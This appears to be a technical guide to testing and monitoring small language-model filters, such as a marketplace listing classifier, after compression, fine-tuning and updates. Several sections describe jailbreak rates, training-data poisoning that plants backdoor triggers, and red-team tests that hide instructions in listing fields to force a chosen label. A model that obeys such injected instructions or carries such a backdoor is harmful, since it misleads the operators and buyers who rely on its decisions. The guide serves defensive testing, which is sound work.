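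Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, found that small models from the Llama, Phi, MiniCPM and Qwen families generally complied with about 10% or fewer of undisguised harmful requests, a better result than in the larger study. Part of the difference may be due to the choice of models, since the larger study included some from early 2023. But on four of the worst-affected models, one jailbreak method worked 20% to 80% of the time and another 30% to 76%.

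Adding Llama Guard 3, an eight-billion-parameter filter, cut these rates to 2% or less. But Yi and colleagues used the same model to judge whether each attack had succeeded, so an attack it missed both times would have been counted as unsuccessful. The filter was also larger than any of the models it protected.

The studies disagree somewhat about whether size affects vulnerability. Wang and colleagues found little correlation between the two, while the second study found that larger models resisted jailbreaks better. In both, models of similar size could differ greatly in vulnerability, so knowing a model's parameter count can't replace testing it.

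Newer results for small models are mixed. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) reports attack success rates from almost zero to almost 100%, depending on the method, but the three models it tested date from 2023 and have seven billion parameters each. Luna is a better guide to current models, and it refused most of the jailbreaks in OpenAI's fixed set.

A fixed set of test inputs can miss what a persistent attacker would find, even on the best models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. Disguising the requests in fixed ways almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies.

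### Poisoned training data and tampered files

An attacker who can add documents to a model's training data can give it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to make a model write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

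The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the attack. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' training text and 0.00016% of the largest models'. A small model is as easy to poison as one 20 times its size, at least in this range.

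The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. This is relevant to a marketplace that retrains its filter on appeals and buyer reports, because dishonest sellers can write both. Neither experiment used a classifier, so it is unclear how many poisoned examples it would take to make a filter pass one seller's listings.

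Ordinary tests are almost useless for detecting a backdoor. A poisoned filter can classify 3,000 random listings perfectly because none of them contains the trigger, and the rule of three doesn't bound the error rate on inputs that only the attacker would send. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of the backdoors, but a deployer who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether the backdoor is gone.

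An attacker can also tamper with a finished model. Anyone can upload a model to a public hub under a name similar to a well-known model's, and the upload can contain altered weights or code that runs when someone opens the file.

### Running the test

The tester first writes down what an attacker can change and see. A seller controls a listing's title, description and photographs, and sees only whether it goes live. An applicant controls one document and may see only a rejection weeks later.

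The tester next runs a fixed set of hostile inputs. For the marketplace, this could start with 300 violating listings that the filter catches. The tester makes hostile copies of each, some with altered wording and some with hidden instructions in every field the pipeline reads, and counts how many now pass. The hidden instructions should tell the model to output the label that the attacker wants. The tester can draw on the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web and published, since 54 templates account for 95% of them. If none of the 300 listings passes with a given kind of change, the true pass rate for that kind could still be 1%.

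A person or program then attacks the filter adaptively, with perhaps 25 tries per listing. The tester sees only what a real attacker would see and reports the share of listings that got through after one, eight and 25 tries. Because a single success may be random, the tester should resend each version that got through. Wu and Lim counted an attack as successful only if it worked in at least three of five new requests.

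Several testers are better than one. In the competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people attacked 13 models over 271,000 times and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Those that worked on the most robust models also worked on many others, so they are a good place to start for a tester with little time.

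The false alarm test needs harmless items that resemble attacks, such as a customer's message quoting a phishing email, a book about counterfeit money or a security engineer's CV. Showing that the false alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 of these items with no false alarms. Without this test, a team might not notice that its model catches attacks by flagging everything that contains a word like "password", including harmless items.

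Some failures have simple remedies. Lin recommends finding hidden text by comparing the text extracted from a document with the text that a program reads from an image of the page. The marketplace can send a listing to a person after rejecting three versions of it, which makes repeated attempts much less useful. It can also hide the model's scores from sellers, since the program that attacked Jev relied on them.

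The last check is on the model file's origin. The deployer should download the file from the developer's own account, record the exact version, and compare the file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one the developer publishes. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the file since the developer published it, but not that the training data were clean, so the deployer should also find out which base model the developer used and what data it was fine-tuned on. File formats that store only numbers are safer than those that can run code.

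## Retesting after compression, fine-tuning and software updates

A matching hash also shows that the model in the pipeline is the one that passed the tests. The tested and deployed models often differ. Before launch, an engineer may compress the model to save memory, train it further on the company's own data or reword the question. After launch, someone may update the serving program, which loads the model and answers requests, or the vendor of a hosted model may replace it without saying so.

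### How decisions change while accuracy stays the same

Each of these changes shifts the model's scores slightly. Most decisions stay the same because their scores were far from the threshold. If the marketplace hides listings that score above 0.1, a listing whose score falls from 0.97 to 0.95 stays hidden. One that falls from 0.11 to 0.09 goes live, and another that rises from 0.09 to 0.11 is hidden. If these reversed decisions fix about as many errors as they cause, accuracy hardly changes.

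*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) measured the effect of compression on reward models, which score two texts so that software can pick the better one. Storing the weights of a one-billion-parameter model in 4 bits instead of 16 changed 119 of its 2,985 decisions. Accuracy fell only from 88.41% to 88.38%, because 60 decisions went from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right.

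Their explanation treats compression as random noise of typical size σ, added to the gap m between the two scores. The chance that a decision changes is then

Φ(−|m|/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap as large as the noise gives a 16% chance, and one twice as large gives 2%. Small models have more narrow gaps. About 25% of the decisions of a model with 0.6 billion parameters had a gap below twice the noise, compared with 7% for one with eight billion. Compression to 4 bits changed 6.8% to 12.3% of the smaller model's decisions, depending on the method, and 1.1% to 1.6% of the larger one's. The formula predicted too many changes for every reward model, but too few for some chat models acting as judges.

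A new prompt or further training can also shift nearly all of the filter's scores in the same direction. The filter then produces more false positives and fewer false negatives, or the reverse, and this change may not show up in its accuracy either.

### Quantisation, pruning and distillation

Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits, is the most common way to shrink a model. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) compares compressed versions of two Cloudflare decision models with the originals on 31,275 public questions. The storage format Q8_0 uses 8 bits per weight, and the formats Q4_K_M and NVFP4 use about 4.

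| Model and format | Decisions changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion, Q8_0 | 183 | 83 | 82 | 18 | 0.00 |
| 9 billion, Q4_K_M | 1,108 | 527 | 413 | 168 | −0.36 |
| 9 billion, NVFP4 | 1,426 | 769 | 472 | 185 | −0.95 |
| 27 billion, Q4_K_M | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | 134 | −0.02 |
| 27 billion, NVFP4 | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | 180 | −0.65 |

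Nearly all the changes were on questions where the original model gave its top answer a fairly low probability. For the 9-billion-parameter model, that probability was below 0.7 on 16% of the questions, and those questions accounted for at least 86% of the changes in every format. A pipeline that sends such low-probability answers to a person would therefore catch most of the changes.

Tests on public questions may still understate the problem for the smallest models. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) compressed the small decision model Laya. One 4-bit method changed 4.3% of its decisions on inputs like those in its training data and 21.4% on unfamiliar inputs, where Laya was little better than chance even before compression. A common way of running models in 8 bits on an ordinary processor changed 30% of decisions on familiar inputs, nearly all because of one layer. Leaving that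 layer uncompressed reduced this to 2.9%. Hugging Face already hosted at least nine 8-bit copies of Laya, and Khan and Tiwari found no published evaluation of any of them.

Pruning removes weights or whole layers. Removing the top six of Laya's 28 layers changed only 0.9% of its familiar decisions but raised its expected calibration error from 5.9% to 39.2%. The pruned model would pass a test that checks only the top answer, even though any threshold based on its probabilities would now be wrong. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error to 3.6%.

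Distillation trains a small model to reproduce a larger one's outputs on the training inputs, but the two may disagree on other inputs. Removing 12 of Laya's layers changed 44% of its decisions on familiar inputs. Training the shortened model on the original's outputs reduced this to 9%, but 45% of its decisions on unfamiliar inputs still differed from the original's.

### Compressing a large model or choosing a small one

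A compressed model can still be the better choice, because the alternative is often a smaller model that was weaker from the start. Lin, Zhu and colleagues compared the two options in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026), using tests of ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness. Quantised versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 63% to 65%, while four models trained from scratch with about half a billion parameters or fewer averaged 45% to 52%.

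The quantised larger models did better on every measure except privacy, where SmolLM2-360M scored 48.6% and they scored 39% to 41%. The paper's conclusion omits this exception. The comparison also uses only one larger model. Elsewhere in the paper, 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-3B average 55% to 56% and score 30% to 32% on fairness, below all four small models. The base model therefore matters at least as much as the compression.

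Pruning did more harm than quantisation. One strict form of pruning cut Llama-3.1-8B's robustness score from 71.6% to 47.3%, but its fairness score rose from 36% to 72%, so the average fell by only four points. Some of the fairness gain may be vacuous neutrality, where a model appears unbiased only because it has become too weak to favour one side.

Blagojevich and Sunderland's results also favour compressing a larger model. At 4 bits in the Q4_K_M format, the 27-billion-parameter model needed 16.6 GB, slightly less than the uncompressed 9-billion-parameter model, and was about 1.5 points more accurate. But the compressed larger model can be much slower. It didn't quite fit on Delaunay's graphics card, where it took about 830 milliseconds per answer, compared with 60 for the smaller model in 8 bits.

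### What fine-tuning costs

Fine-tuning can make a model excellent at one task but much worse at others. Kumar (2026), in *Honest Small Decision Models for Finance*, trained models of nine sizes, from 0.8 to 32 billion parameters, on narrow financial data and then tested them on general decisions. These models were 9 to 45 percentage points less accurate than copies trained on general decision data.

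Training on written policies, such as rules about which trades are allowed, lowered scores by 9 to 23 points, but the models then applied new policies of the same kind almost perfectly. Training on whether share prices later rose or fell lowered scores by 15 to 45 points and had almost no benefit, because no model clearly beat a table of past averages. The smallest model's score fell the most, from 80% to about 35%.

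These figures overstate how much the models forgot, because all the copies started from the same base models and only the general ones had trained on examples from the general benchmark. Forgetting does happen, however. *Chinese Decision* (2026) reports that a finished decision model with 0.8 billion parameters fell from 83.1% to 71.0% after further training on extracting information from text, and to 40% on legal questions. Narrow training can also bias a model's answers. In *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), a model trained only to route requests by intent began to answer "yes" too often.

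Mixing general examples into the training data largely solved the problem in both studies that tried it. Kumar's two-billion-parameter model trained on the mixed data scored 81.4% on general decisions, slightly above the general copy, and 99.5% on policies.

Fine-tuning a filter to answer one question can weaken its other abilities, which doesn't matter if the question never changes. But a marketplace that fine-tunes on counterfeits and later adds recalled toys to the question will need some of those abilities. Before fine-tuning, it should also check whether it needs to. On 129 yes/no policy questions, Kumar's general model and the specialist both made no wrong approvals or rejections.

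Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, which matters for models that write to customers. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, trained three models with 1 to 2.6 billion parameters on medical, legal or financial data, in 216 runs. After training on ordinary medical questions, Gemma-2 2B failed to refuse 11.8% of harmful requests, up from 1.5%, and its score on a test of common false beliefs fell from 0.53 to 0.46. Llama 3.2 1B became slightly more truthful after legal or financial training. For the two models that had refused most harmful requests before training, the share they failed to refuse rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points.

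Attempts to preserve the model's refusals didn't help. One method added examples of good assistant behaviour to the training data, but three runs that differed only in their random starting point failed to refuse 2%, 15% and 69.5% of harmful requests. Each training run therefore produces a new model to test, even when the data and settings are the same.

The scoring code can also change the result. An earlier version of the paper reported a 70% failure rate for Llama after legal training, but the true figure was 10%. The program had missed refusals with curly apostrophes, a flaw Abbas and colleagues also found.

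### New prompts, serving programs and vendor updates

A new prompt can shift every score at once, so the old threshold may no longer fit even if the new wording is better.

Serving programs change answers through rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of addition varies with the program, processor and batch size. Blagojevich and Sunderland measured these effects on 2,400 questions. Restarting the same server with the same settings changed 0 to 22 answers, and switching to another serving program changed 6 to 16. One software library used different low-level code depending on which other packages were installed, which changed 10 to 14 answers. For comparison, 8-bit compression changed 21 to 51 answers and 4-bit compression changed 84 to 139.

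Bugs can do far more damage. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 4-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter model scored 17.7% in one serving program, compared with 57.2% for the original. The same 4-bit file scored much higher in another program. An update can also change what the output means, as when Ollama redefined its "confidence" field.

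The vendor of a hosted model can change any of this without changing the model's name, which may be why one of the models that Zhou and colleagues retested gave different answers days later. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) advises developers to repeat their checks with every new model or version, but they can do this only if they know the model has changed.

### A regression test

A regression test compares a new version with the old one on the same inputs.

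1. Pin every part that can change an answer. Record the model file's hash, its storage format, the prompt, the answer options, the threshold, the hardware, and the versions of the serving program and its packages. For a hosted model, request a dated version if the vendor offers one, and log whatever version each response reports.
2. Store several thousand real inputs with the old version's probabilities and the resulting actions. A vendor may withdraw the old version, and the stored outputs are then all that remains of it. Include each language, rare violations, hostile inputs and some unfamiliar material.
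3. Restart the old version and run it again, preferably several times, to measure the noise. For one compressed model, three restarts differed from each other by 4, 22 and 22 answers.
4. Change one thing at a time and run the new version. The effects of compression and a new serving program can partly cancel out, so a test of both together measures neither.
5. Count the changed actions in both directions, separately for harmful and harmless items.
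6. Check whether the difference between the two directions is more than chance.

McNemar's test does the last step. Let b be the number of decisions that went from right to wrong, and c the number that went from wrong to right. If the new version is as accurate as the old one, each changed decision is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test calculates

(b − c)² / (b + c),

and a result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. With fewer than about 25 changed decisions, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. Kübler and colleagues recommend the exact version in general, and count only changes for the worse as evidence.

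Suppose the marketplace compresses its filter to 4 bits and tests it on 2,000 violating and 4,000 harmless listings.

| | Right to wrong (b) | Wrong to right (c) | McNemar result | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 38 | 62 | 5.76 | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| Harmless | 32 | 8 | 14.4 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| All | 70 | 70 | 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Accuracy on the test set is the same, although 140 decisions have changed. The separate rows show that compression has raised the scores, so the filter now catches more violations but also wrongly flags more harmless listings. Harmless listings make up 99% of real traffic. At a million listings a day, the filter would wrongly hide 15,840 harmless listings instead of 9,900 and miss 380 violations instead of 500. If each wrongly hidden listing costs $1 and each missed violation costs $9, the daily cost rises from $14,400 to $19,260.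 The marketplace may only need a new threshold, which it should choose using listings outside the test set.

Testing both versions of the model on the same items makes the test much more sensitive. To have an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy drop of d when a share f of the decisions changes, a tester needs about 7.84 × f/d² items. If 2% of decisions change and accuracy drops by half a percentage point, that is about 6,300 items. Detecting a drop from 95% to 94.5% with a separate sample for each version would take about 31,000 items per sample.

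The marketplace can run both versions on 100,000 unlabelled listings and label only those on which they disagree, because the others don't affect the comparison. If they disagree on 1%, the labelling takes about three hours. The labellers shouldn't know which version gave which answer.

Kübler and colleagues object to judging a model by the number of changed decisions alone. In their tests, rerunning a model or moving it to other hardware or software changed 1.3% to 2.8% of its scored answers. Two 8-bit setups each changed about 9%, but only one was measurably less accurate, so the count can't show whether a model got worse. The deployer still needs the count as well as the accuracy test, because a seller whose harmless listing is suddenly removed isn't helped when another seller's listing is restored.

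### Full and short retests

A short retest is the regression test above. A full retest also repeats the tests for error limits, bias, calibration, consistency and hostile inputs.

| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| New threshold only | Recalculate the errors from stored scores |
| New serving program, package or hardware | Short |
| 16-bit or 8-bit copy of the same model | Short, with unfamiliar inputs and a calibration check |
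| 4-bit copy, pruning or distillation | Full |
| Any fine-tuning run | Full, plus refusals if the model writes text |
| Reworded question with the same meaning | Short, then a new threshold and the consistency tests |
| New labels or a new meaning for an old one | Full, with new labelled items |
| New version announced by the vendor | Full |
| Hosted model with no announced change | Short, every week |

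A short retest should become a full one if clearly more decisions change than in the noise runs, or if McNemar's test shows a loss on either harmful or harmless items. At Luna's price, the weekly run costs a few cents.

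## Detecting failures that raise no error

A weekly retest on stored inputs shows whether the model's answers have changed. It doesn't detect changes in live inputs, such as when sellers start listing a new kind of counterfeit or a program earlier in the pipeline starts cutting off the last paragraph of every description. These changes cause silent failures, in which the outputs are wrong or worse than before but no error message or alarm appears because every request still gets a well-formed answer. The marketplace may not learn of the problem until a buyer reports it weeks later, if at all.

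Ordinary monitoring software counts crashes and slow responses, so it misses silent failures, which cause neither. Other tools detect changes in data, but *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) finds that teams rarely get signals they can act on. One reason is that the right answers often arrive too late to show whether a change did any harm.

### Six causes and how to recognise them

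Drift is a change over time in the inputs or in what counts as a right answer. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) distinguishes a change in the inputs, as when sellers take up a new product, from a change in the right answer for the same input, which it calls concept drift. If a regulator recalls a toy on Tuesday, a listing that was harmless on Monday becomes a violation, although its text and the filter's score haven't changed. The operator sees nothing unusual and can detect the problem only with new labels made under the current rules.

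A change to an upstream field can do as much damage as drift, and much faster. If someone renames the field that holds the description, for example, the filter could score a million empty descriptions while the operator sees normal traffic and perhaps a jump in the scores. To catch this, the pipeline should check every field before the model reads it, including the field's share of empty values and typical length.

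Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had a failure of this kind on 18 November 2025. A change to database permissions put duplicate rows into a file that its bot-detection model reads. According to Cloudflare (2025), the file normally listed about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200. This crashed the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software, and visitors got error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Rules that block requests with low scores treat zero as a certain bot, so customers with such rules would have blocked many real visitors.

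An automated test detected the incident within three minutes, but the engineers first suspected an attack and took a little over two hours to trace the fault to the file. Cloudflare's email filter had a less noticeable failure: it lost access to one source of sender reputations and kept running, but detected spam less accurately.

Truncated input is harder to spot because the model still receives real text. Many encoder classifiers read at most 512 tokens and ignore the rest. If sellers start pasting long delivery terms at the top of their listings, the filter scores mostly delivery terms, and the operator may see slightly fewer flags. Logging each input's length before and after truncation reveals the problem. The deployer can also insert a canary item, an input with a known right answer, into live traffic. This reveals truncation if the item's only violation is in its last sentence.

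The parser sometimes can't read a small generative model's reply, so the pipeline falls back on a default. If the default is "harmless" and 0.3% of replies fail, 3,000 listings a day go live without any decision from the model. On the operator's screen, they look the same as listings the model judged harmless. The pipeline should record "default used" as a separate outcome so that operators can see when its share rises.

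A guard fails open if it lets items through when it breaks, and fails closed if it stops them. Failing open can be a reasonable choice, since a broken filter that fails closed would hold up a million listings a day. But the outage then looks like an improvement, with faster responses and fewer blocks. The guard in Delaunay's test that used up its output budget on attacks failed open. To reveal such a failure, the pipeline has to count how many decisions came from the model and how many from the fallback. The team should also switch the model off on purpose in a test to see whether anyone gets an alarm.

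Retraining a model on its own decisions is the slowest of the six. The marketplace may label every listing that went live without a complaint as harmless. The filter misses 500 violations a day, so after three months the training data could contain up to 45,000 mislabeled violations, and the next version learns to pass more like them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) notes that corrective action can also remove or change the labels that monitoring needs. If the filter hides a listing, for example, no buyer can confirm that the goods were fake.

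The operator sees steady or even improving test results, because the test labels come from the same source as the training labels. The remedy is to test on random items that people label without seeing the model's decision, and to keep those items out of the training data. A short-video platform described in *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) trains its moderation models on another model's labels, but automatically accepts only those with very high or very low scores. It sends the rest to people, and checkers sample the accepted labels as often as they sample human ones.

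### Why missed violations are hard to find

Wrongly flagged listings are easy to find. The filter flags 19,400 listings a day, and slightly more than half are harmless, so a person who checks 100 flagged listings will find about 51 mistakes.

Of the 980,600 listings the filter passes each day, 500 are violations it missed. A reviewer who checks a random 1,000 passed listings each day, at ten seconds each, spends nearly three hours and finds an average of 1,000 × 500/980,600 = 0.51 violations, or about one every two days. On 60% of days, the reviewer finds none.

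If the number of missed violations doubles to 1,000 a day, the check will find an average of one a day instead of one every two days, and a single day's result will look much the same as before. After three weeks, the check would have found about 21 violations instead of 11, a little more than three standard deviations above normal. By then, 10,500 extra violations would have gone live.

### Better ways to look

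The table compares this random check with methods that find more for the same work.

| Method | Labelling time per day | Misses found on a normal day | Misses found after the filter's misses double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random check of 1,000 passed listings | 2.8 hours | 0.5 | 1 |
| Check of 500 passed listings near the threshold and 500 others | 2.8 hours | 7.6 | 7.9 to 15.2 |
| 500 canary violations | none, once someone has labelled them | 25 | 50 |
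| Stronger model reads 100,000 passed listings, and people check what it flags | 2.9 hours | 46 | 92 |

The second row assumes that the 20,000 passed listings with the highest scores contain 300 of the 500 missed violations. Checking 500 of these listings finds 7.5 violations a day, about 15 times as many as the random check finds in twice as many listings. This sampling can't detect failures where the model is confidently wrong. If a new kind of counterfeit gets very low scores and accounts for all 500 extra misses, the daily count rises only from 7.6 to 7.9. If the extra misses are spread like the old ones, the count doubles to 15.2.

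Canary items make the search unnecessary because the deployer already knows the right answers. The filter misses 5% of violations, so it should miss about 25 of 500 canaries, or about 50 if its miss rate doubles. The standard deviation is √(500 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 4.9, so 50 misses would be about five standard deviations above normal, enough to raise a clear alarm after one day. At Luna's price, 500 canaries of 500 tokens each cost 2.5 cents.

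Canaries contain only violations somebody has already thought of, so a filter can catch every canary and still miss a new scam. They also have to enter at the start of the pipeline, because a canary sent straight to the model will not reveal an empty field or a cut-off description. The last step before publication must remove any canaries that pass the filter so that no buyer sees them, and the team must keep all canaries out of the training data.

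Monitoring the distribution of scores requires no labels, and it would have revealed Cloudflare's zeros within minutes. But it is poor at detecting missed violations. If 500 more violations slip below the threshold each day, the number of flagged listings falls by 2.6%, and the difference between a weekday and a weekend could easily be larger. A shift can also be harmless, as when a holiday brings many toy listings. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) describes this trade-off in general. Methods that track distributions don't need the labels that error tracking requires, but some of the shifts they detect have no effect on performance. Monitoring each language and product category separately helps, because a failure in a small one barely changes the total.

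A stronger model can search far more listings than people can. For the last row of the table, suppose GPT-6 Astra reads 100,000 passed listings a day, which costs $500 for input. About 51 of these listings are missed violations. If Astra catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless listings, people check about 1,050 flagged listings and find 46 violations. That is about 90 times as many as the random check finds, for nearly the same labelling time.

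Comparing two models can't reveal mistakes that both make. The risk is greatest when they share a base model, as many decision models do, but any model that reads only text will miss a problem that isn't evident from a listing's text. A deployer without a stronger model can look for disagreement between alternative versions of the model it has. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a method for this, D3M, and shows that it can ignore many harmless shifts in the input data. D3M's detection rate varied noticeably between runs, so it needs careful tuning.

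Appeals reveal false positives well and cost the marketplace nothing to collect. If half of the wrongly flagged sellers appeal, about 4,950 appeals arrive each day, and a doubling would be hard to overlook. But sellers don't appeal when the filter misses a fake handbag. Buyers' complaints reveal some of these misses, though a buyer who can't tell that the bag is fake won't complain. And if the program that notifies sellers breaks, hardly anyone appeals, so the filter seems to have improved.

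The marketplace should run canaries every day and have a stronger model search for misses. It should also keep the small random check, because it is the only one of these methods that doesn't depend on a guess about where the errors are.

### A control chart for canary items

A control chart is a graph of one number over time, with limits that show how far the number moves by chance. Factories have used them for about a century. The following steps create a control chart for canary items.

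1. Choose the number to plot. Here it is the number of canary violations missed each day, out of 500 that the team draws at random from a larger pool.
2. Collect a baseline from about 20 days on which the pipeline was working properly. Suppose the filter missed 500 of 10,000 canaries, or 5%.
3. Draw the centre line at the expected daily number, 500 × 0.05 = 25.
4. Calculate the standard deviation, √(500 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 4.9.
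5. Draw the limits three standard deviations above and below the centre, at 39.6 and 10.4.
6. Plot each day's number. Investigate at 40 or more, and also at 10 or fewer, because a sudden improvement may mean that the filter has started to flag everything.
7. Keep the limits fixed until the team deliberately changes the pipeline. Recalculating them every week would slowly turn a gradual decline into the new normal.

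A result of 43 needs action, but results of 27, 22, 31 and 24 do not, even though 31 is 41% higher than 22. With these limits, chance alone causes a false alarm about once a year. If the miss rate doubles to 10%, the chart has a 94% chance of showing it on the first day.

Smaller changes take longer to detect. At a miss rate of 7%, the daily count reaches 40 on only about one day in five. A second chart of weekly totals is better for detecting these changes. Its centre is 175 and its upper limit is about 214, well below the total of 245 expected at a 7% miss rate.

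False alarms increase with the number of charts. A team with 50 charts, for different languages and categories, would get about one false alarm a week. It could reduce that number by setting wider limits on the less important charts.

The calculation also assumes different canaries each day. If the team sends the same 500 every day, a model that gives repeatable answers will miss the same 25, so even a change of two or three is worth investigating. This makes a small fixed set a useful addition for detecting changes in the software.

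### Sending uncertain cases to people

Pipelines often send items that score near the threshold to human reviewers. This is expensive at high volume. If the marketplace sends 2% of its million daily listings to review and each takes a minute, reviewers need 20,000 minutes a day, or about 42 eight-hour shifts. At 30 cents per review, that costs $6,000 a day.

A larger model can do some of this work. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) covers when to pass cases from a small model to a larger one and when a single model is better. Astra could read all 20,000 listings for about $100. If it settled three quarters of them, people would need about ten shifts instead of 42.

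Whether review is worth the money depends on how many mistakes the reviewers correct. Suppose the 20,000 listings include 7,000 that the filter would wrongly hide and 300 violations that it would miss. If each wrongly hidden listing costs the marketplace $1 and each missed violation costs it $9, correcting them all saves $9,700 a day, more than the $6,000 that review costs. Reviewers who correct only half of the mistakes save $4,850 a day, which is $1,150 less than review costs.

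People often accept a machine's mistakes, a tendency known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggestion they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

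The researchers had invented the suggestions, and an error rate of 12 in 40 is higher than one would expect from a product in daily use. But an error rate of 30% is normal in a queue of uncertain cases, because the pipeline picks the items the model is most likely to get wrong.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports milder results. People who read X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.8 points less accurate when it was wrong, so the feedback would have helped them even if it had been right only half the time. Students' accuracy fell by twice as much, 9.6 points, when the AI was wrong.

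*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was much weaker when experts worked on tasks similar to their real ones, and five of the nine studies had used online workers with little reason to try hard. This is limited reassurance for a marketplace, because a reviewer with a quota of 480 listings a day has more in common with a hurried online worker than with a specialist in a clinic.

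The design of the review screen also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked AI-generated labels on tables of emissions data. They let more errors stand when they had to supply a correction for each label they rejected. A "reject" button that opens a form will therefore make the filter look more accurate than it is. People with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate overall because they missed fewer of its errors.

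Warning people that an AI can be wrong helps only partly. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people followed wrong advice less often after a warning in two of three experiments. In the third, the warning did not stop them from following wrong suggestions while the AI was assisting them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the strength of this bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

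The marketplace can measure how often its reviewers defer to the model. The simplest method is to add listings with known answers to the queue, show reviewers a wrong model decision on some of them, and count how many they correct. Another method uses the model's calibration. If a well-calibrated model assigns its decisions on the queued listings an average probability of 0.6 of being correct, about 40% of those decisions are wrong, and careful reviewers should overturn roughly that many. If they overturn only 5%, they are probably clicking "agree" without checking. Hiding the model's decision until the reviewer has made one is safer still.

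Reviewers also can't correct mistakes that never reach the review queue. On the short-video platform, errors in the weakest of the five largest language groups were more often false positives, with a rate of 13.2% compared with 8.6%. If the model is confident about these errors, they won't be sent for review, so adding reviewers won't help.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells health record software to hospitals, released a model in 2018 that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a patient, which is far simpler than a language model. Doctors and nurses read its alerts, so it wasn't fully unattended. But it produced no alert for the patients it missed, so those errors were as invisible as the marketplace's missed violations.

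Hundreds of US hospitals had installed the sepsis model by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside test of it. They examined 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 843 of the stays it flagged, about 12%, involved sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A hospital that reviewed only the alerts would not have found the cases the model missed.

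Part of the dispute that followed was about how to define sepsis. According to IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong but used a different definition, based on billing codes. He considered that definition too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so part of the score reflected what they already suspected.

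In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses decision trees and can be trained further on a hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same hospitals. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, about twice the share for the original.

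That threshold was 14 in one health system and 37 in another, on a scale from 0 to 100, so a hospital that copied another system's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected. The new version also has a silent gap because it gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available. The study therefore left out 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. At the University of Michigan, where the share was highest, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching only about 42% of all sepsis cases.

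Wong and colleagues point out that an alert can influence the label used to judge it. Their definition of sepsis requires that a doctor ordered antibiotics and a culture, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. The number of sepsis cases did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small.

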